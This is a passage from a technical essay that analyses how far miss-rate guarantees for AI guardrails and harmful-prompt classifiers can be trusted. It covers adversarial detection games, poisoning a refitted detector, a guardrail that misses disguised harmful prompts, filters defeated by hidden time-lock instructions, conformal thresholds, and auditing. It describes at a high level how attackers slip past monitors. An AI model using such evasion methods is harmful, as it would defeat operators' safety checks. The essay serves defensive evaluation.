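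Under this limit, the adversary's best strategy never needs more than two inputs, and the designer can find the best detector by linear programming. Suppose one input makes up 90% of safe traffic and ten others make up 1% each. Let δ be 5% and Λ be 2 bits. The best detector flags each of the ten rarer inputs half the time. The adversary's best reply is to pick one rare input and send it 44% of the time, and send the common input otherwise. The detector then catches about 22% of what the adversary sends, compared with 5% for random flagging. A deterministic detector can flag only five of the ten rare inputs, so the adversary can avoid detection entirely by using one of the other five instead.

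In simulations with 50 possible inputs, El-Yaniv and Nisenson found that randomised detectors had much lower worst-case miss rates than deterministic ones until Λ became large. When Λ was small, neither kind worked well.

For a chatbot, the benefit of randomising depends on what happens after a flag. If the user can resend a blocked request, a 22% catch rate causes only a short delay. If a flag closes the account, someone who needs ten answers has only about an 8% chance of getting them all.

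The game also justifies flagging low-density inputs better than assuming that harmful inputs are spread evenly. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that flagging low-density inputs is the best deterministic strategy if the adversary's options are symmetrical, which roughly means that an adversary who can concentrate on a common input could equally well concentrate on a rarer one. Without that symmetry, another strategy can catch more. Suppose three inputs make up 6%, 9% and 85% of safe traffic and δ is 10%, so the detector can flag either of the two rarer inputs but not both. If the adversary has to send the three in proportions of 1%, 2% and 97%, flagging the rarest catches 1% of the adversary's inputs and flagging the middle one catches 2%.

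The extended version, *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010), extends low-density rejection to continuous inputs. For such inputs, "low density" again depends on the coordinates, as Le Lan and Dinh later showed, so the designer also has to justify the choice of coordinates.

### Sending what the fit under-weights

One of the three ways an adversary can use a fitted distribution is to look for harmful inputs to which it gives little weight. Errors on these inputs count for little when a classifier is trained and certified on that distribution, so the classifier may handle them poorly. This method requires no knowledge of safe traffic.

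*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that converts each prompt into 384 numbers and gives it a harm score between 0 and 1. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the main test. It also caught every prompt from two families of attack, whose mean scores were 0.79 and 0.63. It caught none of the 60 prompts from a third family, in which the harmful request is disguised, and their mean score was 0.05. If such prompts made up 0.1% of Q, missing them all would lower the guarantee by only 0.1 percentage points, but an adversary can send only prompts of this kind.

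Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 prompts, and Ahmed and colleagues report no false alarms on 2,000 benign prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. That is hard to reconcile with their main test, where precision was 95.2%, meaning that about one in twenty prompts scoring above the default threshold of 0.25 was benign. The false alarm rate at the lower threshold is therefore uncertain. The new threshold is also fitted to the 60 prompts, because they chose it after seeing those prompts' scores. The guardrail caught 75% of them at 0.04 and none at 0.07, so slightly better disguised prompts might score below 0.03 and pass.

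### Imitating safe inputs

When a detector is fitted to safe inputs, an adversary has a reason to imitate them. The detection game suggests that an informed adversary would aim for the middle of the safe region, whereas Ganguly and colleagues assume in *Trust the Typical* that attacks have to fall outside it.

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors that work on top of an existing image classifier. They checked whether the detectors noticed images slightly altered to make the classifier err, and rated only two as even partly robust. These attacks targeted the classifier but not the detector, so an adversary who targeted both would presumably do better.

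The more an adversary's request resembles an ordinary question, the more likely the model is to give an ordinary answer. An attacker who poses as a student may get past the guardrail but receive only what a textbook would say. Counting passed prompts without checking whether the replies were useful will therefore overstate what the attacker gained.

### Moving the fit

Safe use changes over time, so developers refit their models to recent traffic, and an adversary can send some of that traffic. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an adversary can shift a simple detector this way. The detector stores the average of a set of normal examples and flags any input more than a fixed distance from that average. Every input it accepts becomes part of the average.

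An accepted input is at most one radius from the centre. If the detector keeps a fixed number n of examples and discards an old one for each new one, a single input moves the centre by about 1/n of a radius at most, and i inputs move it by i/n. If the detector never discards anything, each new input counts for less than the one before, and the total is at most

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

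The table gives the number of inputs needed when n starts at 1,000.

| Distance the centre moves | Fixed window of 1,000 examples | All examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | at least 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | at least 6,400 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | at least 147,000 |

Keeping everything is much safer, but the detector then adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which was the reason for refitting it.

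These figures assume that the adversary sends all the traffic. Suppose instead that the adversary sends a share ν and that the rest comes from honest users, whose inputs average out at the original centre. When the centre is D radii from where it started, each adversarial input pushes it up to 1/n further out, and each honest input pulls it back by D/n on average. The push and the pull balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, or

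D = ν / (1 − ν)

An adversary who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by an expected distance of at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack goes on. With 10% of the traffic, the limit is 0.11 radii.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest input. In reality, a shifted detector starts to reject some of them, which weakens the pull. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops the updates and restores a safe version if the false alarm rate exceeds α. The limit is then

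(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058, only slightly more than before.

The theory was tested on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulation of one attack predicted to need 15.2%, the adversary succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

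Few attackers could supply 5% of a large chatbot's traffic, but that limit applies only to a detector with a single centre. A richer model has regions that depend on only a few examples, and an adversary needs to supply a large share of those examples, not of all traffic. In tests by Feng and colleagues, adding 20 conversations stopped a detector from flagging most harmless Swahili. If a developer added conversations without checking them, an adversary might need similarly few to stop the detector from flagging a region.

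A distribution fitted to harmful prompts can drift even if nobody tries to shift it. Suppose the operator in the three-kinds example re-estimates Q from the requests the classifier catches. Weapon requests are 1% of what arrives but only 0.3% of what the classifier catches, so the guarantee rises from 99.1% to 99.6%. The classifier hasn't changed; the guarantee rose because the requests it missed weren't recorded.

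### Proved detection around each outlier

Defenders of image classifiers have proofs against a limited form of imitation. A common detector treats an image as an outlier if the classifier has low confidence in its best guess. In work from 2020, a detector of this kind, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.976. The AUROC fell to 0.037 when attackers could change each pixel of the house-number images by up to 1% of its range.

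Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein reported that result in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). They trained classifiers to have provably low confidence around outliers, using interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each layer of the network instead of a single number. Like the box test for a classification head, it takes the worst end of every range at each layer. This gives an upper limit on the confidence for every permitted change to an image, and training lowers this limit.

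The method restricts which networks can be used, because the ranges widen with every layer. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this by adding a small, separate network that estimates the probability i(x) that an image is normal. For K classes, the combined confidence in class y is

i(x) × (the main classifier's confidence in y) + (1 − i(x))/K

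The proof only has to cover the small network. With ten classes, if that network provably keeps i(x) below 0.2 for every permitted change to the input, the combined confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the attacker fools the main classifier completely. On CIFAR-10, the combined system classified 94.99% of normal images correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

| Method | Normal images | Outliers | Largest change per pixel | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, proved under attack |
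|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 3% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 1% | 0.856 | 0.423 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 30% | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 1% | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| Meinke and colleagues | Animals | Aircraft | 1% | 0.998 | 0.674 |

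The proofs are strong when the outliers look nothing like the normal images and weak when they are similar, as expected from the detection game. Both methods also need suitable outliers for training.

The adversary in these proofs can alter an outlier but cannot choose which one. The AUROC is an average over outliers from a particular dataset, and that dataset is again a fitted distribution. Meinke and colleagues considered using the worst case over all outliers but rejected it as uninformative, because a single outlier with high confidence would bring the score close to zero. They also report that no existing method gave a useful bound on how many altered outliers would pass at a practical threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

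Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, criticise both methods for scaling poorly to large networks. Their own certificate works for any classifier. It averages the classifier's output over many copies of the image with random noise added, so it covers the averaged classifier and not the original. It also takes more computation and, in practice, holds only with high probability. Their stated limit on confidence exceeds 1, and so excludes nothing, when the averaged confidence in the unaltered outlier is more than about 0.66. The same argument gives a tighter limit for smaller changes to the image.

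None of this transfers easily to prompts, because text has no agreed counterpart to a small change per pixel.

### What the attacker has to find out

The adversary in the detection game knows r(x) for every input. Kloft and Laskov make a similar assumption, following the computer security principle that a defence shouldn't depend on a secret design. They point out that someone who can observe the protected service can collect much the same normal data that the detector learned from. Safe prompts from public instruction datasets are even easier to obtain.

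Real attackers usually know less. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish attackers who control a copy of the network from strictly weaker ones who can only send queries. An attacker can download an open guardrail and test inputs on it in private, but the operator of a closed guardrail sees each attempt and can respond.

Suppose one in a thousand of an attacker's wordings gets through and the operator closes an account after five flags. Each account then has about a 0.5% chance of success, and the attacker needs around 200 accounts on average. It is reasonable to use the average-case miss rate this way, to estimate how much searching an attacker must do. But an attacker who learns from failures will need fewer attempts than this estimate, and can share a wording that works with others who did none of the searching.

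### Filters with less computing power than the model

El-Yaniv and Nisenson's designer can use any rule, however long it takes to run, but a real guardrail has to use little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit alone can defeat a guardrail.

Their main theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. The filter can't detect an instruction hidden this way because it doesn't run long enough to recover it, as the model does.

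If a filter can't tell the two sources apart, its catch rate is practically equal to its false alarm rate. The same is true against the unrestricted adversary, but here the two distributions may be far apart by a measure like the KL divergence, which helps only a filter with enough computing power to detect the difference.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also assume that the filter can examine the model only by sending it prompts. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads the model's internal activations or uses as much computation as the model. They reply that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter.

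Two more theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions but require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. Another theorem, on output filters, constructs a model and a definition of harm that the filter can't evaluate directly. Even a filter that runs for longer than this model can't distinguish its harmful replies from safe ones.

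Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. This claim is stronger than the theorems support for today's systems, since an ordinary model might not follow instructions hidden in this way. They answer that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million in Ethereum in 2016. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no general proof can show that a low-compute external filter works for every possible model. A guarantee has to rely on something specific about the model it protects, or the system has to abstain when it is unsure.

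### Fixed probabilities for bioterrorists

Risk analysts had a similar dispute about bioterrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk from different pathogens with a tree of possible events. It assigned a probability to each branch, including the attackers' own decisions, such as which pathogen to use. In its review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the US National Research Council objected to treating those decisions as chance events and recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who respond to defences. Brown and Cox later made much the same objection in their argument about terrorism risk.

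In an invented example, analysts give pathogen A a 90% chance of being the attackers' choice and pathogen B a 10% chance, with expected harm of 100 for A and 80 for B. The average expected harm is 98. A new vaccine reduces the harm from A to 10. With the probabilities fixed, the average falls to 17, a reduction of 83%. If the attackers notice the vaccine and switch to B, the expected harm is 80.

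Predicting that attackers will switch to pathogen B also requires estimates of what they want, which pathogens they can produce and whether they will learn about the vaccine. If B is far beyond their abilities, the fixed probabilities are more accurate, and a government that plans for a fully informed and capable enemy may spend most of its budget on an attack that nobody can carry out.

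## Guarantees built to survive a wrong threat distribution

An operator can avoid relying completely on Q without planning for an adversary who can do anything. The operator can prove a guarantee for every distribution near Q, let the system refuse inputs that its data are insufficient to classify, or keep measuring the miss rate after release. Each approach replaces the assumption that Q equals P with a weaker one, but usually leads to more refusals of legitimate requests or more work for reviewers.

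### Setting a threshold from past cases

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking past cases, without fitting a density. Suppose an operator has 19 harmful prompts held out from training, and the classifier's two lowest scores on them are 0.31 and 0.44. The operator blocks anything that scores 0.44 or more. If a new harmful prompt is exchangeable with the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses the prompt only if its score is the lowest or second lowest, which has probability 2/20, or 10%.

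In general, with n calibration prompts and a threshold at the kth lowest score, the probability of a miss is at most

k / (n + 1)

The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores. A poor classifier gets a low threshold, which causes more false alarms. With n calibration prompts, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 prompts.

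The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new prompts. With only 19 calibration prompts, the threshold has about an 8% chance of letting through more than 20% of harmful prompts. With 999 prompts and a threshold at the 100th lowest score, the true miss rate is nearly always between 8% and 12%.

Research papers usually describe the method using sets of labels. The system outputs every label the threshold doesn't exclude, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the correct label. A guardrail has two labels, "safe" and "harmful", and blocks a prompt whenever the set includes "harmful", so 90% coverage on harmful prompts means a 10% miss rate.

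### When the mix of requests changes

If some kinds of request become more common, future cases are no longer exchangeable with past ones. This is a covariate shift if only the frequencies of the inputs change and the correct label for each input stays the same. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that the guarantee still holds under such a shift if each calibration case is weighted by w = P/Q, the ratio of its new probability to its old one (as explained in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos, 2025).

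The operator then chooses the highest threshold for which the new prompt and the calibration prompts below the threshold together have at most 10% of the total weight. With equal weights, one calibration prompt can fall below the threshold, since it and the new prompt make up 2 of the 20 prompts, as before.

Suppose two of the 19 prompts are weapon requests, and such requests rise from 10% to 50% of harmful inputs. Each weapon request gets a weight of 5 and every other prompt a weight of 0.56. When a new weapon request arrives, the total weight is 24.4, and the new request accounts for 20% of it. No threshold can meet the 10% target, so the system has to block every weapon request. Two examples are too few to support a guarantee about half of all harmful inputs.

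The operator also needs to know w, and therefore P. Correia and Louizos estimate suitable weights from unlabelled cases, using the score each new case would get under every possible label. But their bound applies to the average coverage gap over all target levels from 0 to 100%, and an operator usually cares about one miss rate close to zero. Weights can't help if the model's scores change while the inputs stay the same. This happened in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026), where coverage fell from 90% to 74% after language models saw their peers agree on a wrong answer.

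In 2023, Barber and colleagues published a bound on the miss rate when the user fixes the weights on past cases in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. If the cases are independent, the miss rate exceeds its target by at most twice a weighted average of the total variation distances between each past case's distribution and today's.

Suppose an operator collects one harmful prompt a day and the distribution moves by at most 0.0005 in total variation each day. With equal weights on the past 365 prompts, their average age is about half a year, and the miss rate could be 18 percentage points above target. If each prompt counts for 2% less than the one a day newer, the average age falls to 49 days, and the miss rate could be 5 points above target. But the new prompt then has 2% of the total weight, so the operator can't set a target below 2%. The daily limit of 0.0005 is also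 an assumption, and a newly published attack could move the distribution further than that in a day.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, point out that total variation distance ignores where two distributions of scores differ. A change far from the threshold doesn't affect coverage, but it adds as much to the distance as a change near it. Their method, for predicting numbers, uses a distance that accounts for where the scores differ. Across six datasets, it reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, and its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case approach. But the test distributions were unknown mixtures of distributions seen in training, so the experiments didn't test anything like an entirely new kind of harm.

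### Guarantees over an ambiguity set

An operator who can't estimate w can use an ambiguity set around Q instead. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a set with two numbers. The local parameter ε is the furthest any score can move. The global parameter ρ is the share of cases that can change without limit, including into something never seen before. When ε is zero, the set is defined by total variation distance alone, and the additive error is the same as before.

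For harmful prompts, the worst-case miss rate at a threshold t is

(share of Q's prompts scoring below t + ε) + ρ

Suppose an operator has 9,999 harmful prompts and wants to miss at most 5%. Ordinary conformal prediction puts the threshold at the 500th lowest score, say 0.40. To tolerate ρ = 2%, the operator subtracts 2% from 5% and uses the remaining 3% to set the threshold, which moves it to the 300th lowest score, say 0.34. To tolerate ε = 0.1 as well, the operator subtracts 0.1 from that score and blocks everything from 0.24 up. The miss rate stays within 5% for every distribution in the set, but the system also blocks all the safe prompts that score between 0.24 and 0.40.

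If ρ is as large as the target miss rate, only a system that blocks everything can satisfy the guarantee. A target of one miss in a million therefore requires the operator to know that fewer than one harmful prompt in a million is of a new kind.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on images, with a target of 90% coverage. They added random noise to pictures of digits and everyday objects and changed up to 5% of the labels. As these changes grew, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further below the target, while the coverage of their method stayed valid. They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new places. Ordinary conformal prediction again fell short, and reaching 90% required prediction sets containing about 7 of the 182 possible labels.

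### Who chooses the radius

The theorem holds for whatever ε and ρ the user supplies, so the evidence for those numbers matters as much as the proof. In the simulations, Aolaritei and colleagues knew ρ because they had changed the labels themselves. In theory, setting ε requires a limit on how fast the score can change as the image changes. The limit they estimated from data was too loose to be useful, so they chose a smaller one by hand and found that it worked. For the wildlife photographs, they tried many pairs of ε and ρ and found which ones reached 90% on labelled test images. They leave automatic estimation to future work.

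An operator with labelled cases from the new distribution could recalibrate on them. The ambiguity set is more useful for protecting against the next shift, and past shifts give some evidence of how large that shift could be. An operator might measure how far scores moved between quarters, or calibrate on all but one known family of attacks and count how many prompts from the omitted family get through.

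The Good–Turing estimate of unseen techniques can set a minimum for ρ. With 9,999 independent prompts, its margin of error is 1.7 percentage points, so even the 2% in the example meets that minimum only if the estimate is at most 0.3%. Neither this estimate nor the size of past shifts limits what an adaptive adversary will do next.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, choose a margin by attacking the calibration data. They alter each calibration image to make the model less accurate, then set the threshold on the altered images. If later attacks have the same strength, past and future cases are exchangeable again and the usual guarantee applies. If not, coverage depends on which attack was stronger. They prove that, for small attacks, a stronger attack during calibration raises later coverage.

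The real strength is unknown, so Qian and Xing ask over what range of strengths coverage stays close to its target, for example between 87% and 93% when the target is 90%. To a first approximation, the width of that range is

tolerance / (sensitivity × density of scores at the threshold)

where sensitivity is how much one unit of attack strength changes the model's probability for the correct label. If the tolerance is 0.03, the sensitivity 0.02 and the density 0.5, the range is 3 units wide. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves the range upwards without widening it. An operator who prepares for strong attacks may therefore get coverage well above target when attacks are weak, which for a guardrail means unnecessary false alarms.

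The strength of an attack on an image is a single number, the largest change to any pixel. An operator could likewise calibrate a guardrail on harmful prompts that a red team has rewritten, but rewritings don't fall on a single scale of strength. A threshold that works against one style of rewriting may fail against another that changes fewer words.

### Refusing inputs that the data don't settle

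Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, put no limit on how far the new inputs can be from the old ones. They let the system refuse to classify some inputs, and their guarantee has the following set-up:

1. The system trains a classifier h on n labelled inputs from Q, which here includes safe inputs as well as harmful ones.
2. An adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm chooses n new inputs.
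3. The system examines all the new inputs together, without their labels, and decides which to classify and which to refuse.

The theorem limits two rates. The error rate is the share of the new inputs that the system accepts and classifies wrongly. The refusal rate is the share of inputs that it refuses in a fresh sample from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, both are at most

√(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

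where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible way.

The algorithm looks for a rival classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It refuses the inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no more rivals. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some classifier of this type labels every input correctly. If h were wrong on many of the accepted inputs, that classifier would be a rival, so the algorithm wouldn't have stopped. The algorithm also never refuses a training input, so it rarely refuses other inputs from the same distribution.

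The system has to examine the new inputs first because an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it n times. A rule fixed in advance either refuses that input or misclassifies all n copies, whereas the algorithm detects the copies as a suspicious cluster. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues simulated such an adversary and also tested a natural shift from lower-case letters to a mixture with capitals. The system classified accurately in both tests, and the letters it refused were mostly adversarial in the first and mostly capitals in the second.

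This result doesn't conflict with the detection game, because the correct label here depends on the input alone, whoever sends it.

However, the guarantee is weak for a guardrail. A linear head on 768 features has a VC dimension of 769, so with a million labelled examples and a million new inputs, the theorem allows an error rate of 18%. Reducing this to 1% takes about 460 million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some types of classifier, no algorithm can do much better than this square-root rate.

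A 1% error rate is measured over all new inputs, so if one input in 10,000 is harmful, the system could miss every harmful one and still satisfy the guarantee. The theorem is therefore more useful against an attacker who floods a service than against one who needs a single answer. It would also be more useful on a stream of suspicious requests, where a large share is harmful.

Changes in honest use don't affect the limit on errors as long as the correct labels stay the same, but they can cause more refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refusal rate on new traffic is at most the rate on Q plus the total variation distance between Q and the new traffic. If the system refuses 1% of familiar inputs and 20% of honest traffic switches to a new language, it could refuse up to 21% of the new traffic. The limit is tighter for inputs that have only become more common. In this example,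 refusals of inputs that are at most three times as common as before can make up at most 3% of the new traffic.

Refusals therefore mostly affect people whose requests are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven refusals can be harmful, and recommend collecting more varied data where possible or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

The other assumptions are also hard to meet. If no classifier of the chosen type is perfect and the best one errs on a share η of inputs, the combined rate of errors and refusals can't be guaranteed to be below a level proportional to √η. For η = 1%, that is about 10%, ignoring constants. The system also has to collect a batch of inputs before it answers anyone, which is impractical for a chatbot. It could run the check afterwards and use the results to investigate accounts, but by then users would already have the replies.

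### Auditing after release

Conformal thresholds and refusals both depend on data from before a shift. In an audit, the operator takes random cases from current use, has reviewers label them and counts the misses. An audit requires no assumption about how P has changed, but the operator needs a method that allows repeated checks.

An ordinary 95% interval, such as Clopper-Pearson, is valid for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who recalculates it every day has a new chance of error each time, and given long enough is certain to get an interval that excludes the true rate. An interval that stays valid under continual checking contains every p for which

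C(n,x) p^x (1 − p)^(n−x) > 0.05 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of cases so far and x the number of misses.

This comes from a betting argument. Suppose someone starts with £1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the miss rate is p. If the claim is true, the bettor's expected wealth stays at £1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most one in twenty. A bettor who spreads the £1 evenly over all alternative rates has

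1 / [(n + 1) C(n,x) p^x (1 − p)^(n−x)]

pounds after n cases. The interval keeps each p for which this is below 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that it contains the true rate at every check, however many checks there are.

With 6 misses in 6,000 cases, the interval runs from 0.008% to 0.40%, compared with 0.04% to 0.22% for Clopper-Pearson. It is wider because it stays valid even if someone checks the results every day.

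Suppose auditors review 200 harmful cases a day and the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Expected misses rise from one every five days to two a day. If the change happens when the audit starts and misses occur at the expected rate, the interval excludes 0.1% on the third day. If it happens after 100 quiet days, the interval takes 14 days to exclude 0.1% because the earlier cases dilute the evidence.

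The operator can avoid the delay by opening a new £1 bet every day. Each miss multiplies all the open bets by 10, the ratio of 1% to 0.1%, and each case the classifier catches multiplies them by 0.991, the ratio of 99% to 99.9%. The operator raises the alarm when the bets are worth £365 in total. As long as the miss rate is at most 0.1%, the expected total value of the bets never exceeds the amount staked, so false alarms come at least a year apart on average.

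| When the miss rate rises | What the operator checks daily | Time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the audit | Interval from all cases so far | 3 days |
| After 100 quiet days | Interval from all cases so far | 14 days |
| After a long quiet period | Total of the daily bets | About 3 days on average |

A smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.2%, would take several weeks to detect even with bets designed for it.

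These times assume 200 harmful cases a day, because the miss rate is measured only on harmful inputs. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, auditors would have to read two million random exchanges a day to find that many. If they read only 200, they would see a harmful one about every 50 days. An operator can sample suspicious exchanges more heavily and reweight the results to correct for this, but harmful exchanges that look ordinary will still turn up very rarely.

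An audit also can't undo the misses it counts. Three days at the higher rate may be tolerable for abusive messages, but even one complete answer to a weapon request may be too many.

### Using audited cases to find weak spots

An average can hide a group of inputs on which the model nearly always fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will see and fails on every unfamiliar one. This model still achieves the promised 90% coverage.

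The method starts with a small labelled sample from the new distribution. Half of the sample trains an audit model, which predicts whether the existing model will be right about a given input. The other half sets the conformal thresholds, for example one for inputs where the audit model predicts a correct answer and another for the rest. The method guarantees average coverage if the labelled sample is exchangeable with future cases, even when the audit model is poor.

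Coverage within the truly unreliable group depends on how well the audit model identifies that group. Zhou and colleagues prove that it falls short of the target 1 − α by at most

(1 + α) × (share of all inputs put in the wrong group) / (share of all inputs in the unreliable group)

With α at 10%, an unreliable group that makes up 10% of inputs, and an audit model that misplaces 2% of all inputs, the shortfall could be 22 percentage points, which would lower the guarantee for that group from 90% to 68%.

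In one experiment, a model trained to recognise tumours in images from one hospital was tested on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another. The experiment used between 200 and 2,000 labelled cases from the mixture. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of that on images where the model was unreliable. The audited versions had higher coverage on those images, and their prediction sets were not much larger overall.

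Zhou and colleagues mention fraud as a motive, because fraudsters change tactics to avoid detection. But their guarantee covers the distribution behind the latest labelled sample, and they leave continuously changing distributions to future work. An operator would need new labelled cases after each change in tactics.

### The argument from Gödel

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. If the argument worked, it would be a strong reason to prefer continual monitoring to any fixed guarantee.

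The proof starts with the infinite set of prompts that a policy blocks. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each prints at most one prompt, so some blocked prompts are too complicated for any program that short to print. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the prompt. That program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large, so it would be short enough to contradict the proof it found. Therefore, when n is large, the checker can't prove that any particular prompt is this complicated.

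This is a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and the reasoning is valid. But the statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs that print the prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or gets past the guardrail. Vassilev defines the set as the prompts that the policy blocks, so the guardrail stops every prompt in the proof. The theorem also holds for a policy that blocks everything, which no prompt can evade, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow.

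Real systems limit prompt length, so a finite table could in principle list the correct decision for every prompt. Vassilev proves a second theorem for this case, but part of the proof covers situations in which the statement about program length is false, and a checker should not be able to prove a false statement anyway. In practice, as Vassilev also notes, the table would be impossibly large.

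The analogy with Gödel suggests a different limit. An incomplete set of axioms leaves some truths unproved, but it needn't prove anything false. Likewise, a guardrail that accepts only requests it can prove safe would refuse some safe ones, but it needn't accept harmful ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a limit of this kind in its title, for systems that decide what AI agents may do. An operator can work within that limit by tolerating some unnecessary refusals, as in learning with abstention.

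Vassilev's better argument is that language is ambiguous, so safe and harmful inputs overlap. The same overlap limited the detector in the detection game. It explains why a guardrail that people find useful is likely to let some harmful requests through, though it doesn't prove that every guardrail fails.

Vassilev's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is to red-team constantly, update after each new attack, and plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Whether that works depends on attackers' budgets, which an operator can at least investigate.

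### How to word the claim

"Our classifier catches 95% of harmful requests" leaves out everything that the guarantee depends on. With the numbers from the ambiguity-set example, an operator could write:

> Between July and September 2026, we collected 9,999 harmful requests in English from reports of misuse. We used them to set the threshold of version 3 of our classifier at 0.24. A new harmful request has at most a 5% chance of getting through if no more than 2% of requests are of a new kind or score over 0.1 lower than similar requests in that sample. We base these limits on the largest change between quarters in the past two years. The claim does not cover people who can test different wordings on the classifier. We will withdraw it if we change the classifier, if more than 2% of audited requests are of a new kind or score that much lower, or if audits give us 95% confidence that the miss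 rate is above 5%.

The description of the data shows what Q leaves out, which here includes requests in other languages and any unreported misuse. The classifier may well handle unreported misuse worst. The dates matter because the guarantee depends on how new requests compare with those from that quarter. An operator who collects requests continuously can renew the claim each quarter and let the old one expire.

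The operator should give evidence for the tolerated shift. If the operator chose 2% because a larger figure would have caused too many false alarms, they should say so, since a reader would otherwise mistake the 2% for an estimate of how much requests are likely to change.

Somebody has to measure whether the conditions for withdrawal have been met. Without an audit, the miss rate could reach 50% and the claim would still stand. Publishing the number of harmful cases audited each day would let readers estimate how long such a failure could last before the operator noticed. An outside auditor would also help, because the operator has a commercial reason not to find grounds for withdrawing the claim.
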